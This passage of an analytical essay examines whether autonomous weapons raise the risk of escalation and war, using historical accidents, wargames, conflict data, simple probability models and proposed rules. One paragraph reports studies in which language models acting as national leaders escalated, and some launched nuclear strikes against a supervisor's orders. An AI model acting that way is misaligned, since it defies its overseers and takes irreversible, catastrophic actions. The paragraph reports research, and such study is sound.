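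In other ways, fighting is harder to stop or undo than a market crash. An exchange has authority over everyone who trades on it, so it can halt them all at once, but no authority can halt two armies. After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, some as low as a penny a share, whereas the sinking of a ship can't be undone. Falling prices also attract bargain hunters, whose purchases help stop the fall, but no similar group profits by stepping between two fleets.

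Fear of a flash war could be dangerous even if one never happened. *Risky Business*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative summary of Horowitz's views, notes that fighting at machine speed can help a country win faster but can also make it lose faster. A government that expected to lose its air force within an hour would have a strong reason to strike first, or to let its machines fire without human approval. Its rival would have the same reason. Each side, trying only to protect itself, could then give the other more reason to be afraid.

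### A misidentified target

A single weapon can also start a fight by attacking the wrong target. This can happen when its software misclassifies an object its sensors have detected and the weapon fires before a supervisor has checked. If the object belongs to a state that was not fighting, that state has now been attacked.

Automated air defences have made this kind of error for decades. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, strips of metal foil that confuse radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, the USS Jarrett, was in an automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died.

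The American Patriot missile system made deadly errors during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In March its software classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen in the jet. In April a Patriot shot down an American Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between those two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a radar after his aircraft warned him that it was tracking him. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery. The F-16 incident resembles the start of an escalation, because one unit's automatic equipment prompted another unit to shoot. It went no further because both units were American and soon found out.

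In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz attributes the Patriot shootdowns to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. He cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people monitored instruments with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that the aid did not report, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted other indicators that were always right.

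Human supervisors may fail to catch a weapon's mistakes. The Forge argues that the number of errors matters less than the number that supervisors fail to notice. Operators stay alert when a system is wrong one time in ten, but they may stop checking when it is wrong one time in 10,000. Horowitz expects the problem to be worst early on, when people's enthusiasm for a new system exceeds its performance. After some accidents, they may trust it too little.

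Human gunners also misidentify targets, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did in 1988, and Horowitz accepts that algorithms might make fewer errors than people who are tired, angry or badly trained. But machines with a lower error rate could still make more errors in total if they had more encounters. If soldiers made three times as many mistakes per encounter as machines, but machines had ten times as many encounters, the machines would make more than three times as many mistakes overall.

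### How a small error rate adds up

The following illustration uses an invented error rate. Suppose an autonomous weapon wrongly attacks something once in every 10,000 encounters, where an encounter is any meeting with an object that the software must classify. If 100 machines patrol a disputed sea and each has ten encounters a day, they reach 30,000 encounters in 30 days. If the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is

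1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Even with an error rate that sounds excellent for one machine on one day, there would be an average of three incidents a month, so at least one would be almost certain.

Machines that run the same software tend to fail under the same conditions, such as a low sun or an unfamiliar kind of fishing boat, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the 30,000 encounters fall into 300 groups of 100, and within each group the machines are either all right or all wrong. With the same average error rate, the chance of any wrongful attack falls to about 3%, but an error now means 100 wrongful attacks at once, which would look very much like the start of a war.

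A wrongful attack leads to escalation only if it hits something that another government cares about, that government misses or rejects the possibility of an error and answers with force, and the first government responds in turn. Wrecking a buoy probably wouldn't provoke a response, and a prompt apology may end a more serious incident. If one wrongful attack in 50 led to escalation, the chance of an escalation during the month would be about 6% instead of 95%. Nobody knows the true fraction. It depends on how tense relations already are, so it is probably much higher in the kind of crisis that leads governments to send armed patrols.

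### When an opponent takes a malfunction for an order

A government whose ship has been hit must judge quickly whether somebody ordered the attack, and it will judge partly by what it expected beforehand. Suppose that fatal malfunctions happen about once a year on a certain border. In a calm period, the government expects a deliberate attack once in 20 years, so a fatal shot has only about a 5% chance of being deliberate. In a crisis, the government thinks there is an even chance of an attack within the month. The chance of a malfunction that month is about 8%, so the same shot now looks about 86% likely to be deliberate. These numbers are invented, but they show how a reasonable government could excuse a malfunction in a calm period and retaliate for an identical one in a crisis.

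The weapon's owner could hand over the software's records to prove a malfunction, but the records would reveal how the weapon works, and an adversary might suspect they were false. Admitting the error might also be unpopular at home. During a crisis, the owner may need several days to find out what happened, and the adversary may have responded by then.

Both superpowers had false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War, and people caught the errors each time. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for the launch of five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real American attack would involve more than five missiles, and he reported a malfunction. In other cases, someone had accidentally loaded a training tape into a warning system. Altmann and Sauer stress that people had time to double-check because ballistic missiles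 took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours.

Petrov drew on a belief about American strategy that was not in his satellite data. A programmer could write a rule to ignore attacks by only five missiles, but only after thinking of that case. Training a machine on examples is no easier, because there are no records of nuclear surprise attacks. In the 1980s, Soviet intelligence had a program called VRYAN that used signs such as the amount of blood in American blood banks to calculate how likely such an attack was. According to Scharre, KGB officers earned credit for filing reports, so they filed bogus ones.

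The Cold War cases are reassuring about human judgment, but they don't closely resemble the danger from autonomous weapons. Petrov was responding to a warning on a screen, and nobody had died. Someone who has just lost a ship has less reason to suspect a false alarm and more reason to be angry.

### A weapon that nobody can recall

A weapon that works as designed can also cause escalation if it keeps fighting after its owner wants it to stop. For example, a commander might send a weapon to search an area for targets and then lose contact with it. If the commander learned that a hospital ship had entered the area, he could not call the weapon back. If the two governments agreed to a ceasefire, the weapon could still find a target and attack, and the enemy might conclude that the ceasefire was a trick.

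Armies had this difficulty long before autonomous weapons. American and British troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Ghent, because the news had not crossed the Atlantic. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow and carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain thought war had begun and wanted to prepare the torpedo until another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it, a check that an uncrewed submarine would not have.

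Designers have to decide what a weapon does when it loses its radio link to its operators. It could fly home, but then an enemy could defeat every attack by jamming the link. Jamming therefore gives commanders a reason to let the weapon continue on its own, while making it harder for them to call it off. Keeping the link open is also risky, because its signals may reveal the weapon's location and an enemy might learn to send false orders. Underwater weapons can hardly maintain a radio link at all, since radio barely penetrates seawater.

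The simplest way to keep autonomous weapons from fighting on after a ceasefire is a timer. If a drone must stop searching after 20 minutes, a ceasefire can start 20 minutes after the last launch. A submarine on a three-month patrol needs either a far longer timer or regular trips to the surface to check for orders, which make it easier to find. The problem is therefore manageable for the short-range drones now common in Ukraine, but much harder to solve for long-range weapons, where autonomy is most useful.

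### Authority to return fire

Armed forces usually let their units defend themselves without asking permission, because a unit under attack could be destroyed while waiting for an answer. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) refer to giving machines the same authority as "automated self-defense". They argue that in some circumstances a state would in effect have delegated the start of a war to a machine. Their examples are unstable encounters between autonomous aircraft or underwater vehicles, and automatic responses to cyber-attacks.

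The table sets out an imaginary case at sea, in which both governments have given their machines permission to return fire.

| Event | Last human decision behind it |
|---|---|
| A's patrol boat takes a fisherman's distress flare for a missile launch and sinks one of B's uncrewed boats | A's order to patrol, given a week earlier |
| B's other boats fire back | B's rule on self-defence, adopted a year earlier |
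| A's missile battery on the coast attacks B's boats | A's rule on protecting its vessels, adopted two years earlier |
| B's air force bombs the battery, killing its crew | A decision by B's commander, made during the fight |

The first shot is an accident. The next two are inadvertent escalation, because each government chose its rule deliberately but didn't foresee how the two rules would interact. By the time a person decides anything, B's commander knows that a missile battery on A's soil has attacked his fleet. He may not know about the flare, and bombing the battery may seem to him a moderate response.

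Sailors with the same permission could produce the same sequence, but each of them can hesitate. A gunner might notice that the first boat had stopped firing, or realise that the flare was only a flare. A machine can pause or check again only if its designers built that in.

Cyber-attackers are also hard to identify, because they often work through computers they have taken over in other countries. A program that automatically strikes back at the apparent source could therefore damage a hospital's network in a country that had nothing to do with the attack.

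Erskine and Miller discuss existing technology and think AI will inevitably and soon contribute more directly to decisions on the use of force. They distinguish automated self-defence from software that only advises leaders, who still make the final choice. They worry that leaders who mistake a program's fluent imitation of reasoning for real judgement will hand over decisions too readily. They are warning about the future and do not cite a conflict that a machine has already started.

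*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) describes border patrol systems accidentally firing on one another as one possible route to a larger war. Clarke and Whittlestone think the spread of autonomous weapons would raise the risk of a global catastrophe, but they find it hard to tell a plausible story in which the weapons cause one directly. The imaginary case at sea suggests why, since the machines account for three boats and some missiles, and people would have to keep escalating the conflict for it to get much worse.

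### RAND's wargame with thinking machines

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND described a wargame in which players managed a conflict involving both AI and autonomous systems. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals on which deterrence depends, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

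A pilot who sees an enemy aircraft turn away may take it as an offer to stop fighting. Software that only estimates threats may treat the same aircraft as an easier target. If the software's side then shot it down, the opponent would have lost an aircraft by showing restraint and would be less likely to show restraint again.

The players also changed the autonomy settings of their systems to signal resolve. A government that lets its machines fire without permission is telling its opponent that it can no longer hold them back, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. But an opponent can't see a change in software, so the government could take the risk without sending the signal. It would also be removing its main protection against accidents when an accident would do the most harm.

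The researchers also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because an attack on them would kill people and so make a response more likely. Yet replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment to an ally. These two results are somewhat in tension, and the researchers call their report exploratory. A single game can reveal a possible path to escalation that planners had overlooked, but not how often escalation would happen that way or whether the same players would have escalated with crewed ships.

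Burgess Laird, who worked on the game, argued more firmly in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis* (2020) that autonomous weapons were likely to create significant risks of escalation between the United States and Russia, whatever military advantages they brought. He also complained that exaggerated forecasts dominated the debate, such as President Putin's claim that the leader in artificial intelligence would rule the world.

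A different kind of wargame puts language models, the software behind chatbots, in the place of national leaders. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) summarise two such experiments in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models make military and diplomatic decisions for imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate at first, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options, though peaceful actions were more common. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models and found that some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not remove the danger. These experiments are relevant to whether commanders should take advice from a chatbot or let one decide for them. They provide almost no evidence about autonomous weapons, since the network that recognises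 a tank in a drone's camera does not make foreign policy decisions. Companies have also replaced most of the models since, so the results may not apply to those a general staff would use now.

### Circuit breakers

Markets have rules that automatically stop trading when prices move too far. Scharre thinks there is no good equivalent in war, where nobody can make both sides pause. But a government can limit its own machines without waiting for an agreement between states to prevent incidents.

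A government could cap the number of shots, so that a patrol of drones may fire 20 times and must then wait for an officer to renew its permission. In the calculation about A and B, the cap stops the exchange before the multiplier makes it much larger. But it could be disastrous in a real attack, because an enemy who knew the limit could use up the shots by sending 20 cheap decoys first. A government might accept that risk for a patrol in peacetime but not for the defences of an aircraft carrier.

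People have more time to intervene when opposing drones start farther apart. They have no chance if two swarms are 100 metres apart, but if slow drones start 50 kilometres apart, officers have many minutes to ask what is happening. A government could also let its machines fire freely at other machines but require a person's approval for any target that might have people aboard. Errors would then usually destroy equipment, and states have tended to retaliate less for that than for deaths.

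For high-stakes systems, Scharre recommends having a second, independent system confirm an alert before anyone acts on it. If each system gives a false alarm once in 100 cases and their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm together only once in 10,000 cases. A camera and a radar might be independent in this way, unlike two cameras facing the sun. However, a defender against a fast missile doesn't have time for the second check.

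Horowitz gives a more general reason for optimism, in an article mainly about nuclear weapons. Armed forces want their weapons to work, test them thoroughly and dislike losing control of them. Leaders want to keep their options open in a crisis, so they have good reason not to hand the choice to a machine. Detecting a launch faster could even help, by giving leaders more time to think before impact. Scharre agrees that American officers generally want people to stay in control, and notes that navies have seldom used the automatic modes of their air defences in conflict.

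Competition may weaken these habits. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would let machines make lethal decisions only when things happen faster than people can react. He conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider. Horowitz's argument is also strongest for nuclear weapons, where an error could destroy a country. An air force that loses a few cheap drones to a software fault may decide that speed is worth those losses. Such a fault does little harm until it causes a drone to hit another state's crew, and by then the software may be in thousands of machines.

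### Whether it has ever happened

There is no publicly documented case in which fighting between machines escalated a conflict without a human decision. The Phalanx and the Patriot have hit friendly forces by mistake, but those forces had no reason to start a war over it. When Israel and Iran exchanged attacks in February 2018, people ordered the raids that widened the fighting.

The Forge cites the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh as a case in which drone operators' errors led to escalation. It argues that Azerbaijani operators hit civilian areas because they saw the battlefield through a narrow camera and received more data than they could absorb, and that both sides went on to strike each other's towns. But people flew those drones, and both armies also fired rockets and missiles at towns. The case may show that a poor view of the battlefield makes war more brutal, but it doesn't involve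 machines escalating by themselves.

Most of the literature consists of scenarios. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, for example, Leys constructs five in which autonomous weapons might change the course of a crisis between the United States and an adversary. Horowitz writes that there is not yet enough evidence to judge how AI affects nuclear stability, and that there are logical arguments on both sides. A RAND study for the US Air Force found that a single technology usually contributes to the failure of deterrence but is seldom the main cause, and that the risk is greatest when several technologies act together. A flash war might need such a combination, with fast missiles, jammed communications and automated defences all leaving people less time to think.

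The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because the conditions for one have been rare. Ukraine and Russia use enormous numbers of drones, but people still control most of them, and the two countries were already at war, so a malfunction could hardly start a war between them. Few rivals at peace have stationed autonomous weapons within range of each other. If such weapons had met 1,000 times, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a wrongful attack each time, there would be about a 90% chance that no wrongful attack had happened.

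## Whether more small conflicts mean more large wars

Autonomous weapons may make crises both more frequent and milder, though the evidence for milder crises is better. If both effects are real, the number of large wars depends on which is bigger.

### The break-even point

The expected number of large wars in a year is the number of crises multiplied by the average chance that a crisis grows into one. Ten crises a year at 2% each give 0.2, or one large war every five years on average. Twenty crises at 1% also give 0.2. Doubling the number of crises is therefore harmless, as far as large wars are concerned, only if the average chance at least halves. In general, if crises become *m* times as frequent and their average chance of growing changes from *p* to *p*′, large wars do not become more frequent as long as

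***p*′ ≤ *p*/*m*.**

If crises triple, the chance has to fall by two thirds.

The average covers every crisis, including those that still put soldiers at risk. Suppose machines replace crews in six of the ten original crises and also lead to ten new ones. The four crises with crews keep their 2% chance of becoming a large war and contribute 0.08 large wars a year. To keep the total at 0.2, the sixteen machine crises can contribute only 0.12, or a 0.75% chance each. Restraint over lost machines would have to cut the chance that each becomes a large war by more than 60%, even though the number of crises only doubled.

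In Lin-Greenberg's wargames, no team that lost a drone recommended a strike, which looks like a larger reduction than that. But the games ended after one decision, so they did not measure the chance of a large war.

### When one crisis affects the next

The calculation assumes that crises are independent and equally likely to escalate, but rivals remember their previous crises. Each side may learn from skirmishes how strong the other is, which removes one reason to fight a bigger war. This argument predicts that most conflicts should be small and short, which Williams tests in *Uncertainty*, a chapter of an online textbook. Most conflicts are small and short, but this would also be true if most quarrels were not worth a war, and Williams accepts that the result does not confirm the argument.

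Repeated crises can also build grievances and weaken restraint. An air force that has shot at drones every week for a year may be quicker to shoot at a crewed aircraft. Suppose two rivals have twenty crises, and the first has a 1% chance of growing into a large war. If that chance stays the same for every crisis, the expected number of large wars is 0.20. The expected number falls to about 0.09 if each crisis reduces the next one's chance by a tenth, and rises to about 0.57 if each raises it by a tenth.

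Replacing soldiers with machines may make the worse case more likely. If Gartzke is right, rivals will learn less about each other's willingness to suffer when robots do the fighting. Their grievances can still grow, as Poland's did after a year of Russian incursions.

New crises would probably also involve states that already have many. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, by Kristina Kempkey, Seán Boddy and Catherine Ge-Wang, cites research in which roughly 5% of pairs of states accounted for a disproportionate share of conflicts and wars. Ten extra crises between India and Pakistan would probably be more dangerous than ten spread among states with no history of fighting each other.

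### How often small clashes have become wars

Most small clashes between states have stayed small. Williams sorted two centuries of militarized interstate disputes by decade. In the worst decade, nearly a quarter of that decade's disputes reached the level of war, and in many decades far fewer did. Disputes with no battle deaths were the largest group throughout, and very few disputes lasted a year.

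Williams used a version of the Correlates of War data corrected by Gibler and Miller. *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) reports that the original contains thousands of errors. Some of them affect how often disputes seem to become wars. For example, the original lists a dispute between Germany and Belgium that ended with the German invasion of May 1940, and also lists Belgium as a participant in the Second World War during the same months. Anyone who counted the two entries separately would record a small dispute and a large war, and miss that the first grew into the second.

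The data also do not distinguish clashes between machines from clashes between people. On Gibler and Miller's scale, a border violation is a display of force and an attack is a use of force, whether or not anybody dies. Flying a drone over a border would presumably count as a display of force, and shooting it down as a use of force. The records end in 2014, so they mostly describe clashes in which somebody's life was at risk.

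*Revenge of the Experts* (Rao, 2026) gives rates for more serious confrontations, using data from the International Crisis Behavior project. The project records a crisis only if leaders perceive a serious threat, have limited time to respond and face a real possibility of fighting. Since 1945, about a quarter of these crises have passed without violence, 17% have become full-scale wars, and the rest have led to clashes. A shootdown that the drone's owner ignores would not be recorded, so 17% would greatly overstate the risk of full-scale war from an average drone incident.

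Crises that began with violence led to serious clashes or full-scale war 61% of the time, compared with 19% for those that began with a non-violent military move, such as a mobilisation. A crisis that begins with the destruction of a drone could develop like either kind. If it develops like one that began with any other attack, the absence of a crew does not reduce the risk of escalation. But if it develops like a mobilisation, three such crises are about as dangerous as one that begins with bloodshed.

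According to Rao, 69% of crises in which leaders saw a threat to their country's existence led to serious clashes or war, compared with 37% of crises with lower stakes. If machines could turn every existential crisis into a lower-stakes one, the chance that a crisis led to serious fighting would fall by slightly less than half, so doubling the number of crises would still increase serious fighting.

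A crisis without deaths can also have very high stakes. Many researchers study only disputes in which soldiers died because they assume the others had no real chance of becoming wars. The University of Alabama's *Do Not Select on Fatal Conflicts!* argues that this excludes the Sudetenland crisis of 1938 and the Berlin Blockade, either of which could have led to war in Europe. A confrontation between machines could be just as dangerous if the dispute behind it were as serious.

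### How small wars grow

*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compares battle deaths from one year to the next in conflicts already under way between 1946 and 2008. Deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold, or even a hundredfold, as to fall by the same factor.

These even odds still make conflicts larger on average. If a conflict that killed 1,000 people this year is equally likely to kill 10,000 or 100 next year, the average of the two outcomes is 5,050 deaths. Civil wars tended to subside once they were very large, but wars between states remained at risk of growing. The finding about wars between states is less certain, because the data contain only 97 year-to-year changes from 18 such conflicts.

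When Clauset and colleagues left escalation out of their model, it could not produce wars as large as real wars. This suggests that very large wars mostly grow from smaller fighting, so each additional small war between states is another chance for a large one.

Their figures can also be used to estimate how far milder wars could make up for more frequent ones. Among wars between states since 1823 with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the chance that a war exceeds a given number of deaths is roughly proportional to that number to the power of −0.53. If machines halved the deaths in every war, a war would reach 100,000 deaths only if it would previously have reached 200,000. Wars with at least 100,000 deaths are about 1.44 times as common as wars with at least 200,000 (2 to the power of 0.53), so halving deaths would make up for only a 44% increase in the number of wars. Cutting deaths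 to a tenth would make up for about 3.4 times as many wars.

This rough calculation uses data from 95 wars and assumes that machines reduce deaths by the same proportion in wars of every size. That probably overstates the reduction in large wars, because a government that runs out of robots in a long war can send soldiers, and both sides can attack cities.

### The count of conflicts in 2025

The number of armed conflicts is rising. Kempkey and colleagues cite an Uppsala count of 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the highest since 1946. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, reports 65 such conflicts in 35 countries in 2025. According to Rustad's summary, this is six more than in any earlier year, so Uppsala seems to have revised its 2024 figure to 59 or fewer.

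Most of these are civil conflicts, but conflicts between states have increased faster. Their number rose from two in 2023 to four in 2024 and eight in 2025, according to Developments Today's *Global Conflict Data Reveals Alarming Trends*. Rustad notes that several dormant border conflicts turned violent.

Drone attacks increased over the same period. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, counts 364 drone strike events worldwide in 2018 and more than 42,000 in 2025. But about four fifths of the events since 2018 were part of the war between Russia and Ukraine. Those events are evidence of how armies fight a large war that had already begun, but not much evidence of why other states started fighting.

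Fighting between non-state groups points the other way. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, according to Kempkey and colleagues. Yet Gunnarsson (2026) reports in *UCDP* that deaths in conflicts between non-state groups, including cartels, fell to about 14,500 in 2025, the lowest since 2013. Cheap drones have evidently not made every kind of conflict more deadly. But the UCDP data would not show an increase in clashes between machines in which nobody died.

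### A model of how great powers are drawn in

Kempkey and colleagues ask how a conflict that does not begin between great powers could become a war between them. They multiply four terms:

**conflict rate × great-power involvement × escalation × (1 − de-escalation).**

The result is an expected number of wars over a period, because the first term is a rate, though they call it the probability of great-power war given a smaller conflict. The table shows how they expect each term to change as AI advances.

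| Term | Meaning | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict rate | How often conflicts occur that could plausibly attract great powers | Somewhat likely to rise |
| Great-power involvement | Chance that great powers support opposing sides | Likely to rise |
| Escalation | Chance that their involvement leads to a direct confrontation | Likely to rise |
| 1 − de-escalation | Chance that diplomacy and restraint fail to stop it | Somewhat likely to rise |

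AI here includes surveillance and faked video as well as weapons. Involvement may rise because AI makes it cheaper and easier to deny. Escalation may become more likely because an autonomous weapon could hit a great power's forces by mistake, and because leaders would have less time to decide. Disinformation could make it harder for rivals to trust each other's messages in a crisis, although better early warning might help them.

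The following numbers are invented to show how the terms combine. Suppose there are ten relevant conflicts a year, great powers take opposing sides in 20% of them, 10% of those escalate, and de-escalation fails in 10% of the cases that escalate. That gives 0.02 great-power wars a year, or one every fifty years. If all four terms rise by a quarter, the rate is about 0.049 a year, or roughly one war every twenty years. But if escalation becomes half as likely because states react with more restraint when they lose machines instead of soldiers, and the other three terms rise by a quarter, the rate is again about one war every fifty years.

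Kempkey and colleagues judge only the direction of each change, not its size. "Likely to rise" means that they are fairly confident of an increase, which could be tiny. Whether large wars become more frequent depends on the sizes of these changes, so the model cannot answer that question, but it does show what somebody would have to measure to answer it.

Even the historical values are uncertain. Estimates of how often allies honour their commitments, which bears on involvement, range from 23–30% of all treaty obligations to about 75% of specific military commitments. The terms also affect one another, since more involvement through proxies may come with less escalation. From 2014 to 2022, Russia fought in eastern Ukraine through proxies, partly so it could deny involvement and avoid a direct clash with the West.

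The strongest evidence against the model's prediction that more small conflicts mean more large wars is the Cold War, which produced dozens of proxy conflicts but no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the risk was high and that people managed it. They point out that American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, and that great powers' promises to defend allies failed to deter an adversary in 41.4% of 58 cases. These figures show that the period was dangerous, but not that proxy wars were the main danger, since a false alarm about missiles can happen without one.

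The lack of a war between the superpowers is also only weak evidence that proxy conflicts are safe. If there had been 40 proxy conflicts, each with a 2% chance of leading to a superpower war, the chance of no such war would still have been about 45%. The record is zero only if we count just wars between the two superpowers, since American and Chinese armies fought each other in Korea for more than two years.

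The four-term model does not cover direct clashes between great powers. If China sank an American submersible off Taiwan, the two countries would be in confrontation from the start. Kempkey and colleagues have a second model in which smaller conflicts make great-power crises more frequent or more dangerous, but they take the underlying rate of those crises as given and do not estimate the risk of great-power war.

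### The stability-instability paradox

Nuclear weapons might keep large wars rare even while small ones multiply. Small Wars Journal's *Nuclear Stability-Cyber Instability* traces this idea, the stability-instability paradox, to the strategist Glenn Snyder. In Robert Jervis's version, the more stable the balance is at the level of all-out nuclear war, the less stable it becomes "at lower levels of violence". Two states that are sure neither will start a nuclear war can fight over a border post without much fear that the fight will escalate. If so, autonomous weapons would add to an incentive for small conflicts that nuclear weapons had already created, and nuclear weapons would stop most of the extra clashes from growing.

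Others expect nuclear weapons to discourage small wars as well as large ones. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) quotes the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who thinks nuclear weapons make states more cautious about using any military force against each other. Advocates of the stability-instability paradox answer that a threat to use nuclear weapons over a minor clash is hard to believe.

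Statistical studies of nuclear-armed states have produced conflicting results. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that the odds of war drop sharply when both states have nuclear weapons, but that such states take more risks in low-intensity disputes. E-International Relations' *Ignore the Paradox* describes a 2015 study in which Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller found that pairs of nuclear states were neither more nor less likely than other pairs to fight wars or low-level conflicts. Few pairs of states have both had nuclear weapons, so a single war, such as the 1999 war between India and Pakistan, can change the results considerably.

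In *Nuclear Opportunism*, Park sees the paradox in the conflicts of 2025, when states fought limited wars with high stakes. But nuclear deterrence is decades old, so it alone cannot explain why the number of wars between states rose so quickly after 2023.

Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, argues that conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. This is the reverse of the stability-instability paradox, and it suggests that leaders avoid small wars they think could turn nuclear. If they judge that danger correctly, the small wars they fight will mostly be ones that are unlikely to grow. The risk comes from leaders who underestimate the danger, for example because they do not realise that their drones are destroying radars the enemy needs to detect a nuclear attack.

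The protection that the paradox describes is also missing when only one side has nuclear weapons. Rauchhaus found that both disputes and wars were more likely in that situation. The main case for moral hazard is a nuclear power using machines to attack a weaker neighbour, which would often have no nuclear weapons of its own.

Even between two nuclear powers, fewer large wars might not mean fewer deaths. Suppose nuclear weapons double the number of crises from ten to twenty a year but cut the chance that each grows into a large war from 2% to 0.2%. The expected number of large wars falls from 0.2 to 0.04 a year. Expected deaths from large wars fall only if each war kills less than five times as many people as before, and a nuclear war could easily kill more than that.

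## Rules proposed to lower the risk

A rule could target any step toward escalation, but making one step less likely may make another more likely. For a rule to work in practice, rivals must be able to check that the other side is obeying it, and obeying it must not put a country at too great a disadvantage in a war.

### Keeping soldiers beside the machines

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want to preserve the political consequences of going to war, so they propose that no army send autonomous weapons into combat without a meaningful human presence on the battlefield. The soldiers could work in teams with the machines or fight separately in the same area. Governments would not field combat formations made up only of machines, and manufacturers would not design weapons for use where there are no friendly soldiers. The proposal also asks AI researchers to resist military use of large general-purpose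 models, because these models would probably make it easier to build machines that can operate without people.

The effect depends on how many soldiers count as a meaningful presence, which the proposal doesn't specify. Suppose an invasion by soldiers alone would cause 10,000 casualties. By Mueller's rule of 15 points for each tenfold change in casualties, a mixed force that suffered 5,000 would gain the government only 4.5 points of support, and most of the restraint would remain. If the government sent only a hundred soldiers and ten became casualties, it would gain 45 points, and little restraint would remain. A government that wanted a war with few casualties would therefore send the hundred soldiers and claim that they were a meaningful presence.

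Outsiders could check this rule more easily than most rules about software, because satellites and journalists can find a brigade, which needs food, shelter and ambulances. The rule is vaguer at sea. An uncrewed submarine might be 200 kilometres from the nearest crewed ship, and somebody would have to decide whether the two are on the same battlefield.

The rule would also deliberately expose soldiers to death. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that a commander may not order people to take a potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve a good aim in a way that safer means cannot. He concluded that armed forces have a duty to use uncrewed aircraft where these work as well as crewed ones. For example, an officer who has a working bomb-disposal robot but sends a sergeant to cut the wires by hand has plainly done wrong.

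Strawser was defending remotely piloted drones, not autonomous weapons, and his duty applies only when the aim is good, so it gives an aggressor no right to a safer invasion. But a rule about human presence could hardly apply only to unjust wars, because almost every government claims that its own war is just. The rule would therefore endanger soldiers in just wars too. A defender of the rule could answer that this danger makes governments think before they fight. That may be true, but a soldier who died under the rule while defending her own country would have died partly to discourage some other government from starting a different war.

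Between rivals of similar strength, the rule could also undo the restraint that remote-controlled weapons make possible. With people back beside the machines, rivals might clash less often but have more reason to retaliate after each clash. The proposal therefore makes more sense for a strong state attacking a weak one, where the main danger is that the attack happens at all.

A rule requiring infantry beside robots would weaken Ukraine's defense, because in places Ukraine has no infantry to put there. An exemption for countries defending their own territory would help Ukraine, but Russia would invoke it too, because it claims to have annexed much of eastern and southern Ukraine.

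Legislatures could make war politically harder for leaders, and doing so wouldn't risk anybody's life. Congress could extend the War Powers Resolution to machines, so that a president who sent only robots would still need its approval after 60 days. It could also require a special tax for every war. Sarah Kreps argued in *Taxing Wars* (2018) that American voters have held leaders less accountable for wars since governments began to pay for them by borrowing. A tax would at least make voters notice a war in which none of their own soldiers died. But neither measure would restrain a government that doesn't depend on voters, and a legislature that wanted a war could waive both.

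### Public reports and observers

Because autonomous weapons make secrecy easier, Simmons-Edler and colleagues want governments to publish detailed reports on what their weapons can do, where they deploy them and what happens as a result. They also want journalists and independent watchdogs to have access to any operation that uses advanced autonomous weapons, with some of the watchdogs inside command centres. An observer there could see whether the "human in the loop" examines each target or just presses a button, which no official statement reveals.

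The United States has tried public reporting on drone strikes. In July 2016 the Obama administration reported 473 strikes outside recognised war zones between 2009 and 2015, and said they had killed between 64 and 116 civilians. Outside groups had counted several times as many civilian deaths. President Obama ordered further reports every year, but President Trump cancelled the requirement in 2019. Such reports are possible, but their accuracy depends on the government's own counting, and a president can cancel a requirement that a previous president created by order.

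Reports would show few or no dead soldiers on the government's own side, so they would not restore the restraint that casualties impose. They could still make a war harder to defend politically if they showed dead civilians or broken laws, since both reduce support for drone strikes in surveys.

Openness could reduce the risk that rival governments disagree about who would win a war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that states disclose the broad capabilities of their weapons and where they have deployed them. States can fairly safely disclose how many machines they have, but it is less safe to disclose the quality of the software, which rivals are most likely to misjudge. Publishing reports six months late would protect current operations, but the reports would not help a rival interpret a crisis as it happens.

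The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a September 2026 meeting in Geneva where the American delegation proposed a weaker form of openness. States would voluntarily tell one another how they apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons. This would require little of states, but a government with something to hide could decline.

### Human approval and limits on time and area

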